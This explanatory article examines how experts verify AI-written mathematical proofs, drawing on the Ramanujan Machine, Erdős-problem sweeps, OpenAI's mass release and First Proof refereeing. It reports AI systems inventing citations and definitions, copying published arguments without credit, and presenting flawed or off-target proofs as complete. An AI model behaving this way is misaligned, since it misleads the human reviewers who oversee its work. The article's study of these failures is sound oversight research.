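Proofs of individual formulas have continued to appear. *A Rigorous Proof of a Ramanujan Machine Identity for -π/4* (2026) proved one in January, and *Analytic Proof of a Quartic Continued Fraction Identity for 8/π²* (2026) proved another in February. In April, Shvets's *The Domb Apéry-limit and a proof of the Ramanujan Machine conjecture Z2* (2026) proved a formula for 12/(7ζ(3)) from the 2020 list. Apart from simple factors, the numerators of the formula's cut-off fractions are the Domb numbers 1, 4, 28 and so on, and the denominators form a companion sequence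 that follows the same rule. It was therefore enough to show that the ratio of the companion sequence to the Domb numbers approaches 7ζ(3)/24. Mathematicians had listed this limit as known in 2008 but gave no proof or reference. Shvets proved it using modular forms, highly symmetric functions well beyond the school algebra used for the *e* formula.

Proofs from the public also need checking. The Ramanujan Machine page for suggested proofs mixes real arguments with requests for help and numerology, such as a "Smartacus conjecture" about π and *e*. Ten entries each include a photograph of an "algebraic proof" of a formula listed as unproved, and the list shows no verdict on any of them.

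### Were the formulas worth proving?

One objection is that many of the formulas were easy, already known or of little interest. A contributor to the page of suggested proofs pointed out that some of the automatic results were equivalent to a known result on *e*. The project's community page credits a formula to two people in March 2021, but the team found an equivalent one in the appendix of a book a month later. In the 2020 list, five of the 11 proved formulas for *e* follow the same pattern and differ only in starting at 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6.

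Brier, Naccache and Yifrach-Stav (2022) showed in *A Note on the Ramanujan Machine* that many of the listed conjectures stem from one algebraic observation, which lets a computer generate and prove infinitely many more.

Raayoni and colleagues had conceded part of this in advance, calling some formulas "in retrospect simple to prove" and warning that others might be simple generalizations of known results. They argued that the novelty was in the method. Rediscovering a known formula without any prior knowledge shows that the program works, and the same program can be applied to constants that mathematicians know very little about. The team did not know whether the unproved formulas would also be easy to prove.

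The reply fairly defends the search, but it doesn't make the early proofs better evidence about oversight, because people's success with easy formulas is a poor guide to whether they could keep up with hard ones. The formulas were more valuable as a collection than individually.

### One structure in place of many proofs

To find more formulas, the team needed a search that didn't have to guess the constant first. *Algorithm-assisted discovery of an intrinsic order among mathematical constants* (Elimelech, David and colleagues, 2023) describes one based on an odd regularity in the earlier results. Cutting off one old continued fraction for 4/π after five steps gives 29,520/23,184, but both numbers are divisible by 144, so the fraction reduces to 205/161. The team named such heavy cancellation factorial reduction, and saw it in formulas for many constants but very rarely elsewhere. Thousands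 of volunteers' computers could therefore test separate batches of fractions for it without exchanging results. The search found hundreds of new formulas.

With so many formulas to compare, the researchers noticed infinite families and then a structure behind them, the conservative matrix field. The rule that produced 1631 from 261 and 49 amounts to multiplying by a 2 × 2 matrix, a square table of four numbers. A continued fraction is therefore a long product of matrices, one for each step. A matrix field assigns such matrices to the steps on a grid, *M*ₓ for a step to the right and *M*ᵧ for a step up. The Ramanujan Machine site gives the condition they must satisfy:

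*M*ₓ(*x*, *y*) *M*ᵧ(*x* + 1, *y*) = *M*ᵧ(*x*, *y*) *M*ₓ(*x*, *y* + 1).

Going right and then up must give the same product as going up and then right. Raz, Shalyt and colleagues (2025), in *From Euler to AI*, use a field for π that passes this test. It has a third coordinate, which stays at 1 in this example. Starting from *x* = 1 and *y* = 2, the two routes give:

```
right, then up:   [ 1    2 ] [ 1    2 ]   [ 2   8 ]
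                  [ 1    4 ] [1/2   3 ] = [ 3  14 ]

up, then right:   [ 1    1 ] [ 1    3 ]   [ 2   8 ]
                  [1/2  5/2] [ 1    5 ] = [ 3  14 ]
```

Any two routes between the same points therefore have the same product, just as a hiker's net climb depends only on where the walk starts and ends. Each direction across the grid gives its own sequence of fractions. Because the field connects these sequences, a single theorem can cover infinitely many formulas. In *An Infinite Family of Apéry-like Recurrences for Euler's Constant* (2026), the grid has five dimensions, and every direction from the origin that meets certain convergence conditions gives fractions that approach Euler's constant, about 0.577.

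Raz and colleagues measured how much of the existing literature a single matrix field could cover. They extracted about 278 million mathematical expressions from 455,050 papers, then used language models to sort them and numerical tests to confirm them. This produced 385 different formulas for π, which reduced to 153 when each was rewritten in its simplest standard form. They proved relations between 360 of the 385 formulas (94 percent), and 166 (43 percent) came from a single matrix field. People had missed such links too. For example, L. J. Lange published a formula in 1999 that Lord Brouncker had derived in 1656.

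The proofs of these relations are easy to check. If *A*(*n*) and *B*(*n*) are the matrices for step *n* of two formulas, the program looks for a third matrix *U*(*n*) such that

*A*(*n*) *U*(*n* + 1) = *U*(*n*) *B*(*n*) for every *n*,

up to a common factor. It uses numerical values to guess *U*, and algebra then confirms the equation for all *n* at once. *U* is thus a certificate for the relation.

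A unifying theorem can reduce the labor per accepted result. If it takes *H* hours to prove and covers *k* formulas, and fitting each formula into it takes *m* hours, the labor per formula is *H*/*k* + *m*. If the theorem behind the 166 formulas took 500 hours, that would be about 3 hours each plus the fitting, which a computer mostly does. Recruiting more people to prove the formulas separately would shorten the wait but leave the hours per formula unchanged. The reduction depends on the claims having something in common, however. Of the 385 formulas, 219 did not come from that field, and 25 had no proved relation to any of the others.

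Finding the common structure still took some human judgment. *Unifying Structure for Ramanujan's 17 Series for 1/π*, by Shalyt, Leibtag and colleagues, describes how people and an AI agent placed all 17 of Srinivasa Ramanujan's 1914 series in matrix fields. The people first guessed the wrong type of field. The agent scanned many fields and proposed candidates, but the people noticed that a promising one had the right limit and the wrong irrationality measure, a number that describes how efficiently a formula's fractions approach the limit, so it was a different formula. They switched to a larger type of field, and once the team had placed one series correctly, the agent extended the method to all 17.

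### When AI systems write the proofs

In July 2026 the project reversed the usual arrangement by asking the public to prove its formulas with AI. Of the challenge's ten problems, eight had unpublished proofs known to the organizers and two were open conjectures (The Ramanujan Machine, 2026). To avoid an "overwhelming verification process", the organizers gave priority to formal proofs, then to derivations in computer algebra systems, which manipulate formulas symbolically. They would evaluate proofs written only for human readers "when possible".

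The 228 submissions to the Ramanujan Challenge came to 4,802 pages and more than a million lines of code. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports verdicts on 137 written proofs for the challenge's eight problems, excluding superseded versions. Reviewers judged 54 correct (39 percent), 30 partial and 53 seriously flawed. Each problem received at least two correct proofs, although the leading models had solved none of them from a single prompt when the challenge opened. One solver with no higher mathematical education found a simpler proof than the official one.

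Sorani and colleagues count the tokens their AI tools used but not the reviewers' hours, so the labor per accepted result is unknown. They also tested whether AI could take over the grading. Three models matched the human verdict on 66 percent of the written proofs. Giving the models AI-written summaries of each submission made them stricter but no more accurate. Wrongly accepted proofs fell from 7.1 to 4.9 percent of all verdicts, while the share of correct proofs that the models marked down rose from 28 to 36 percent. The human verdicts are an imperfect standard, since a single reviewer judged each part of a submission.

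One of the two open conjectures received a complete proof in Lean. It states that an integral built from a knot's polynomial equals 4π²/85, and its author had found it by numerical experiment. Three other submissions to this conjecture also included Lean code, but one proved only partial results and the other two contained no formal statement of the theorem. The second conjecture, about how much cancels in the fractions that Roger Apéry used to prove ζ(3) irrational, received only partial solutions and remains open.

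## Machine proofs in bulk: the Erdős problems and OpenAI's October 2026 release

The organizers of the Ramanujan Challenge had reviewers ready and already had proofs for most of the problems. Elsewhere, machine proofs have arrived in large numbers with nobody assigned to read them. This happened first on the website that collects the open problems of Paul Erdős, a prolific Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, and again in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in one day. Google DeepMind, which ran a system on the Erdős problems, and OpenAI both disclosed how many problems they had tried, so readers can calculate their success rates.

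### A list of problems that anyone can answer

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, started the site in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which Erdős problems people had solved. Erdős had scattered them over many papers and letters and sometimes stated them vaguely or ambiguously. Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Each problem has a page with a status (roughly, "open" or "solved") and a discussion thread. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that 685 of the 1,105 problems were open at the end of October 2025. When Quanta published its article the following year, the list had grown to 1,217 problems, 652 of them open.

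"Open" on the site means little more than that nobody has reported a solution there. Sawhney and Sellke found published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved, and noted that mathematicians had wasted effort on problems whose answers were already known.

People submit an answer by posting it in the problem's thread, where other readers look for mistakes and earlier solutions. In December 2025, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price began giving batches of problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333, which he believed was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

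By January 4 the pair had a proof for Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. Barreto used Aristotle, an AI tool from the startup Harmonic, to check the proof in Lean. Another participant had ChatGPT write up the result. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) mentions that Tao keeps a public wiki tracking such AI contributions.

This system depends on volunteers who can judge an argument. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the models' solutions, and Barreto has helped him find experts who will. Others skip this step. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people increasingly post papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI has written and checked, and that "no human is going to read it". Some of the best readers have also withdrawn. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, stopped trying once AI began to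 solve them, and Tao has stepped away from the site's community to get other work done.

### Thirteen useful answers from 700 problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest count of what such a sweep produces. The team of 24, led by Google DeepMind, ran a research agent called Aletheia on 700 problems that the site listed as open. Aletheia writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, checks it and revises it. An AI verifier filtered the answers, and human experts graded those that remained.

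| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed the machine filter | 212 |
| Ambiguous cases, left out of the grading | 12 |
| Answers graded by people | 200 |
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but only under an unintended reading | 50 |
| Correct, but already in the literature | 8 |
| Correct and apparently new | 5 |

Of the 200 graded answers, 31.5 percent contained a valid proof of something, 6.5 percent answered the intended question, and 2.5 percent gave a new answer to it. The experts therefore had to grade about 15 answers for each one that answered the intended question, and 40 for each new one. If grading took an hour per answer on average, that would be about 15 and 40 hours of work, respectively. The 13 answers to the intended question amount to 1.9 percent of all 700 problems, which is consistent with the 1 or 2 percent success rate that Tao gave for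 systematic sweeps.

The machine filter removed 488 problems from the experts' workload, but 137 of the 212 answers it passed were wrong. The count also can't show how many correct proofs the filter rejected. A stricter filter would leave the experts less to read but would probably reject more correct proofs.

The 50 answers to unintended readings, which make up 79 percent of the valid proofs, are especially hard for a checker to handle. A reader who goes through one line by line will find no mistake, and has to know what Erdős meant to ask in order to reject it.

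In a February revision, Feng and colleagues reclassified Problem 935 from a new solution to a rediscovery, which they said reduced the number of new solutions to five. Quanta Magazine later counted four new solutions and nine old ones. The old ones include Problem 397, for which the system found its own proof. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, this "open" problem had appeared in a 2012 Chinese team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. For others, including Problem 333, the system located the published solution.

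Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without knowing or naming the source. A rediscovery helps someone who only wants to know whether a claim is true, since the older proof confirms it independently. But it does not show that people can check what they could not have found themselves, because somebody had already found the proof.

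In May another Google DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5 percent. The team tried only problems that already had a formal statement. Fixing the statement in advance prevents a machine from proving a different version of the problem, but the proof's usefulness then depends on how well the statement captures the original problem.

### One missing condition

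The stronger version of Problem 75 shows how a proof can be valid but not answer the question. It concerns infinite graphs, which are networks of infinitely many vertices, some of them joined by edges. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colors needed to give every vertex a different color from its neighbors. An independent set is a group of vertices with no edges between them. Vertices of the same color form an independent set, so graphs with large independent sets often need few colors.

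Erdős wanted to know whether a graph could need an uncountable number of colors even though every finite piece of it has a large independent set. In the table, ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity, and *c* is a fixed positive number, such as 1/4. Feng and colleagues give both versions of the question, which differ by one condition:

| | Version the system answered | Correct version |
|---|---|---|
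| Number of vertices | any | ℵ₁ |
| Chromatic number | ℵ₁ | ℵ₁ |
| Every *n* vertices contain | an independent set of at least *cn* vertices | an independent set of at least *cn* vertices |

Aletheia's answer is a graph built from an ordered collection *D*, with a vertex for every pair (*x*, *y*) in which *x* comes before *y*. An edge joins two pairs when the second element of one is the first element of the other, as with (1, 2) and (2, 3). Any *n* vertices of such a graph contain a large independent set, which can be found by tossing a coin for each element of *D* that appears in them and keeping the pair (*x*, *y*) if *x* came up heads and *y* tails.

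Each pair has a 1 in 4 chance of surviving, so on average *n*/4 survive, and some outcome of the tosses keeps at least that many. No edge can join two surviving pairs, because their shared element would have to be both heads and tails. The independent-set condition therefore holds with *c* = 1/4, however large *D* is.

The number of colors needed grows much more slowly than *D*. If *D* has 2^κ elements, where κ is an infinite number, then κ colors are enough. If *D* has ℵ₁ elements, it is no larger than 2^ℵ₀, where ℵ₀ is the size of the set of whole numbers, so a countable number of colors is enough. To force the graph to need ℵ₁ colors, the proof uses a *D* with 2^ℵ₁ elements, which is always more than ℵ₁. The graph therefore has too many vertices to meet the missing condition, and with a smaller *D* it would need too few colors.

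People had to repair the proof even for the easier question. One step was invalid, and the team fixed it by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms can neither prove nor refute. They also found an invented reference in a side remark. A 1982 paper by Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi, which Aletheia did not cite, contained essentially the same result.

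Aletheia wrote this proof in prose. If the easier question and the repaired proof had been written in Lean, the kernel would have accepted them, even though they don't solve the intended problem. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of machine work in formal mathematics, treats the comparison with the intended problem as a separate review. Here, a specialist had to notice that a sentence lacked a condition on the number of vertices, though it made sense without one.

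### OpenAI releases 372 results in one day

OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 contained 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems from across mathematics and theoretical computer science. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

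The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the release four days later. They report that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63 percent of the 372 problems and solutions of special cases for another 27 percent. Complete Lean proofs came with 42 percent. Converted into approximate numbers, this gives:

| | Problems | Share of the 4,000 tried |
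|---|---|---|
| Results released | 372 | 9 percent |
| Claimed as full solutions | 234 | 6 percent |
| With a complete Lean proof | 156 | 4 percent |

These are rates of claims, whereas the Google DeepMind figures are rates of answers that experts accepted. Nobody can calculate an equivalent rate for October until people have checked the other results and compared the formal statements with the problems. The totals have also changed since then. Torres cites a November update in Quanta Magazine that mentions 377 results.

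OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By October 10, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research at this level. Seventeen faulty proofs would be few for a release of this size if experts had read all of it. After four days they can't have read much, so the count reflects where they had looked more than how many errors remain.

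One of the best-known results, in a 199-page paper, concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which control how evenly the primes are spread. The zeros whose location was in doubt lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on its center line. The paper proves that none of them lies in the outer eighth on either side. This was the first result to exclude zeros from any strip of fixed width, and a machine proof of the full hypothesis followed in November. The October paper came with a Lean proof, and someone outside OpenAI published a replication of the check. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a hidden mistake.

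A second famous result was much harder to check. In 1970 mathematicians completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. OpenAI's model wrote a 62-page proof that the same is true when solutions can be fractions. The argument relies on two other new papers from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote. A reader who finds no fault in the 62 pages still can't accept the result until someone has checked both papers. A delay in checking one paper can therefore delay other results that rely on it.

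Checking the formal statements was slow too. Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed that the statements matched the original problems. Torres notes that, more than a month after the release, Buzzard found that many of the Lean proofs had not even had the standard tests of whether a file proves the theorem it states. These tests are automatic, so a lack of expert time is a poor excuse for the delay. OpenAI could have run them before the release and published the output with each proof.

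### Who should do the checking

The strongest complaint about such releases predates this one. *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026), drafted in the summer and revised in late September, argued that machine-written papers would break the journal system. Editors already struggle to find a single referee, even for excellent papers, and referees mostly work for free. Tao had suggested that people who verify and digest machine proofs should receive some of the prestige that now goes to whoever proves a theorem first. Weinreich doubts that this will attract anyone, because checking a flood of AI papers "sounds boring". He expects the companies to propose machine referees instead, which would leave people passing messages between machines.

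The usual reply is that formal proofs remove most of this labor. OpenAI's earlier release, in August 2026, supports this. It covered ten problems, all with Lean proofs, and OpenAI said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it took responsibility for the proofs' correctness. noze points out in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* that someone checking the translation into Lean had to read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages.

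The Google DeepMind count allows a rough test of the reply. Suppose Aletheia had been able to write a Lean proof for each of its valid answers, using its own reading of the problem. The kernel would have rejected the 137 wrong answers with almost no human effort. People would have had to read 63 statements instead of 200 proofs, which is about five per useful answer instead of 15, and a statement usually takes far less time to read than a proof. But they would still have had to recognize the 50 answers that didn't address the intended problem and search the literature for the other 13. A trusted formal statement written in advance would have excluded most of the 50 as well, provided it didn't contain an error like the one in Problem 75.

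So the reply is right about proofs that come with Lean code and a statement people already trust. The August release nearly fit that description, but the October release fit it less well. Weinreich's complaint fully applies to the about 216 of its 372 results that had no complete Lean proof, because OpenAI left readers to find any errors in them.

Writing trustworthy statements also takes work from people who know both Lean and the field. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, an online discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) called for many open problems to have "challenge files", the trusted statements that comparator needs. Timothy Chow replied that this is manageable for a famous conjecture but much harder for an ordinary theorem in a new preprint, where the average referee would struggle to establish that the Lean theorem matches the written one. This difficulty probably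 affects the roughly 100 October results that settle only special cases, since nobody would have had a reason to formalize those cases beforehand.

AI developers can pay for some of this work. Google DeepMind maintains a collection of formally stated open problems, which at the time of the discussion needed more than 4,000 lines of supporting Lean code beyond Mathlib. One participant, Yaël Dillies, said the company was more or less paying for work on that code, starting with definitions that many Erdős problems use. This includes proving basic facts about each definition, which can show that it means what people intended. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs on understanding the major results that AI produces. If the money goes only to major results, hundreds of lesser ones will still depend on volunteers.

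## First Proof: what it takes for experts to referee machine proofs

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, recruited referees before the machine proofs arrived. On the Erdős site and after OpenAI's October release, nobody had agreed in advance to read the proofs. In June 2026, about 30 specialists refereed 39 machine proofs for First Proof, all on problems whose solutions had never appeared in public. The project published every problem, proof, referee report and computing bill, so we can estimate how much expert labor each accepted proof took.

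### A first round with no referees

*First Proof* is named after the baking stage in which a whole batch of dough ferments before the baker shapes it into loaves. In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had answered each in about five pages or less and kept the answers off the internet so AI systems could not look them up. The public had about a week to try the questions before the answers came out on February 13.

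The eleven authors had no formal plan for grading submissions. A question can have several correct proofs or counterexamples, so an expert has to read each solution. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet.

It was also unclear whether the proofs were the work of humans or models. The rules barred human mathematical help, but Scientific American reported that several submissions seemed to come from weeklong dialogues with a model. One team, which the blog Silicon Reckoner quoted in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, acknowledged "limited human supervision" and said it had sometimes suggested that the model retry promising strategies. The February batch therefore has no usable success rate.

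### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

The organizers ran every test of the second batch themselves. They collected ten problems from fields as different as computability theory and metric geometry (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each problem had an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages, which another expert had checked. The contributors also tried their problems on several public models, which solved none of them.

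Four systems took part. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got a single prompt for each problem. The other three came from academic teams and were harnesses, programs that call public models many times to plan, draft and check a proof. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. One harness, ProofCouncil, produced nothing for Problem 6 because of repeated errors on OpenAI's side, which left 39 proofs to grade.

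The organizers hid the systems' identities behind animal names such as Ocelot and Marmot. They sent each proof to two or three referees, and an editorial board then gave it one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or rejection. An error counted as minor if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof could not get a verdict below minor revisions, however badly written it was.

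The board judged five proofs essentially flawless and asked for minor revisions to 12. Both verdicts counted as passes, so 17 of the 39 proofs (44 percent) passed. Three needed major revisions, and the board rejected 19. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing proof.

| System | Team | Passed | Computing cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich, Aarhus and others | 6 of 9 | $3,186 | $531 |
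| Moonshot | UCLA | 5 of 10 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 5 of 10 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus | Princeton | 1 of 10 | $1,014 | $1,014 |
| All four | | 17 of 39 | $9,116 | $536 |

The Momus team reported a technical fault that had corrupted its run, so its single pass probably understates what the harness can do.

The referees wrote two or three reports on each proof, for a total of 78 to 117, or 4.6 to 6.9 per pass. They read the proofs at a two-day meeting at Harvard. If all 30 worked both days, they spent 60 person-days, about 1.5 per proof and 3.5 per pass, not counting the time spent recruiting referees and preparing problems. A pass from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $23 in computing, so expert time was by far the scarcer resource.

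More computing can save referees some of that time. ProofCouncil had one failure for every two passes, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had one for every pass. ProofCouncil cost about $508 more per pass, but for each pass it saved the referees from reading half a failed proof, or about three quarters of a working day at 1.5 person-days per proof. This estimate is rough because the difference between the two systems comes from very few problems.

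Whether checking a solution was easier than finding one depended on the problem. Problem 6, about lattices built from trees, had taken its two authors four or five months of serious effort. At the Harvard meeting, three referees found two machine proofs of it correct and recommended rejecting another. Problem 7 asked whether a newly defined kind of space can always be shrunk to a point. Its authors had found in three or four hours that the answer is no, and had spent most of them trying to prove the opposite. The referees had to verify four different machine-written counterexamples, and may well have spent longer on them than the authors spent on the problem.

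The referees also had a correct human solution to every problem, which overseers of a superhuman system would lack. Their reports often compared the machine's argument with that solution.

### Careful with easy steps, vague about hard ones

Many of the machine proofs covered routine steps in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. One proof for Problem 9 included an explanation that (*d* − 1) − *b* = *d* − *b* − 1. For Problem 8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote clearly about the easy material but gave the crucial step one vague paragraph. It relied on standard arguments that were not sufficient and cited important works in the field that had nothing to do with the claim. This is a severe case of the loss of "natural friction" that Tao warned about, because the detail drew readers' attention away from the hard steps.

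An invented citation often covered the gap. For Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It cited Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who contributed the problem, but the paper contains no such statement. For Problem 10, Momus made up a definition of the central concept and credited it to a paper written before anyone had defined that concept in the generality the problem required.

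Problem 3 concerned sums of random variables. The UCLA harness and ChatGPT each based their proofs on a version of a comparison lemma that did not appear in the sources they cited for it. Referees constructed a counterexample to the UCLA harness's version. Even a slightly weaker form of ChatGPT's version is an open conjecture, probably at least as hard as another conjecture that mathematicians have worked on for almost 40 years.

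An expert can expose an invented citation by opening the cited paper, but deciding whether the missing step is true can take much longer. ProofCouncil's proof for Problem 8 relied on a "fact" attributed to the literature. The referees couldn't find it there, thought it was probably true, and spent a lot of time looking for a proof. They had some ideas but agreed that a full proof would take substantial work. The board rejected the submission after a debate over whether to ask for major revisions instead. Outside a benchmark with a deadline, review of this proof would probably have stalled.

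Some correct proofs also failed to cite their sources. Problem 2 was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had settled in a 2025 paper. Three systems solved it by adapting Schwartz's argument, in some places line by line and with the same labels, but two never cited the paper. One referee noted that a bibliography listed older work on the subject and called it "pretty shocking that mine is not." Missing citations also make checking harder, because a referee who knows that most of an argument comes from a published proof can concentrate on what the machine changed.

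### Problem 5: a correct proof and a convincing failure

Problem 5 concerns a randomly moving string with both ends fixed at height zero. If *u*(*x*, *t*) is its height at position *x* and time *t*, the string obeys

∂*u*/∂*t* = ½ ∂²*u*/∂*x*² + *δ*₀(*u*) + noise.

The first term on the right smooths out bends in the string. The middle term, a Dirac delta, pushes the string upward infinitely hard, but only where its height is exactly zero. The noise jolts the string at random at every point and every moment. An equilibrium, or invariant measure, is a probability distribution over the string's possible shapes that stays the same as the string moves. The task was to prove or disprove that there is at most one equilibrium.

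Mathematicians already knew of one equilibrium, but the usual ways of ruling out a second require a gentler push than a delta function. Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti took four to five weeks to prove that there is only one. Mattingly wrote that the proof had required the right mix of people, since some had the idea and others knew how to get the necessary estimates.

ProofCouncil found a different proof. It first removes the delta term, leaving a simpler string whose equilibrium is well understood. It then limits the delta term's effect using the stochastic sewing lemma, which splits time into short pieces and combines estimates for each. The effect is small enough that if a set of shapes has probability zero in the simpler string's equilibrium, the full string also has probability zero of being in that set at any later time, whatever shape it started from. A second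 equilibrium would have to occupy its own set of this kind, so it cannot exist.

All three referees rated this proof essentially flawless. It also proves a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the human proof does. The computation cost $313.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempt cost $11 and was also presented as a complete proof. It correctly identified the same kind of result, one that holds from every starting shape, as the key point. But it justified that result by citing a published theorem as if it covered every starting shape, when the theorem covers only almost every one.

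A simpler process shows why this ruins the argument. Suppose a point jumps every second to a random number between 0 and 1, with all numbers equally likely, unless it is at exactly ½, where it stays forever. From almost every starting position, the point spreads evenly over the interval, and the even spread is an equilibrium. Staying at ½ is a second equilibrium, and ½ is the one starting position that "almost every" leaves out. In the same way, the theorem ChatGPT cited cannot exclude a second equilibrium among the shapes it leaves out.

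The three referees recommended rejection, and Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate. ChatGPT and ProofCouncil gave the same final answer, so checking only the answer would not have helped. The other two systems were easier to judge because they marked the gaps in their solutions. The UCLA harness listed conditions that would imply uniqueness and noted that it had not proved any of them, and Momus labeled its own solution partial.

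### A penalty for wrong proofs

The third batch, in October, used ten new problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), about 30 referees again graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them, and scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. This time a wrong proof could score below zero. First Proof (2026) explained in its announcement of the results that it wanted to encourage systems to give no answer instead of an incorrect one.

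Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that scores ran from −1 to 1, with a proof counted as correct from 0.5. A system that submitted nothing got zero. Suppose a correct proof earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and a system has a probability *q* of being right. Its expected score is *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1, which is positive only if *q* is above one half. In June, a wrong proof had carried no penalty, so submitting a hopeless one never scored worse than submitting nothing, though it took up the referees' time.

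| System | Main models | Correct, out of 10 | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra | itself | 7 | $36 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | not in the announcement |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with 5 not submitted | not in the announcement |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | about $2,000 |

Siege, a harness from Anthropic, was the system that used the new rule. It submitted five proofs, and three were correct, so referees read 1.7 proofs for each correct one. If it had also submitted five wrong proofs, they would have read 3.3. Withholding proofs works only as well as a system can recognize its own mistakes, and two of Siege's five still failed. GPT-6 Astra submitted all ten proofs but needed only 1.4 readings per correct proof because it was right more often.

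First Proof describes ProofCouncil's nine as two more than in the previous batch. That fits the June verdicts only if ProofCouncil gets credit for Problem 6, the one it lost to server errors. The organizers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved that problem. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gave the best June system "six or seven" of the ten.

Combining the two batches into one success rate would be misleading because the problems, systems and grading rules all changed. Still, the same rough estimate of labor for October gives at most about 2.6 person-days per accepted proof, since thirty referees met for two days and accepted 23 proofs.

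Writing and attribution improved less than correctness. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions got negative average scores for exposition, even though nearly all its proofs were correct.

### Filtering proofs before experts read them

In June, 22 of the 39 proofs that referees read did not pass. An AI filter could remove some of the wrong ones first, but it might also discard correct ones. That would be the worse mistake, because it could lose a discovery, while a wrong proof that gets through takes up some of an expert's time. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore limit the share of valid solutions that a filter may wrongly reject, then look for the filter that rejects the most invalid ones within that limit. They call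 this one-sided verification.

An obvious way to filter proofs is to ask a model many times whether each one is correct and reject it if enough of the answers are no. Nie and colleagues tried up to 64 votes per proof and found that the benefit leveled off, mostly within the first few dozen. Extra votes only give a more exact estimate of how the model tends to judge the proof, and that judgment may be wrong.

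Their own method, OSVerify, divides the work into error proposal and error validation. For error proposal, a model splits the solution in two and then splits each half again, which gives up to seven overlapping parts, including the whole text. For each part, a model sees the full solution but concentrates on that part and lists anything that might be wrong, which produces many false alarms.

For error validation, a model gets the problem, the solution and one proposed error. It checks whether the error is real and, if so, serious enough to invalidate the solution. In the main experiments, it did this 16 times for each error. Suppose a solution has three proposed errors, and the model classifies them as serious in 2, 5 and 13 of the 16 trials. The solution's score is the highest share, 13/16 or 0.81, because one serious error is enough to invalidate it. If the cutoff is 0.75, the filter rejects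 the solution.

The method relies on it being easier to assess a specific objection than to search a whole proof for an unknown mistake. Nie and colleagues tested this on solutions to First Proof problems that people had labeled valid or invalid. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging individual proposed errors. They chose models too weak to solve such problems reliably, to imitate the case where proofs are beyond the checker's ability.

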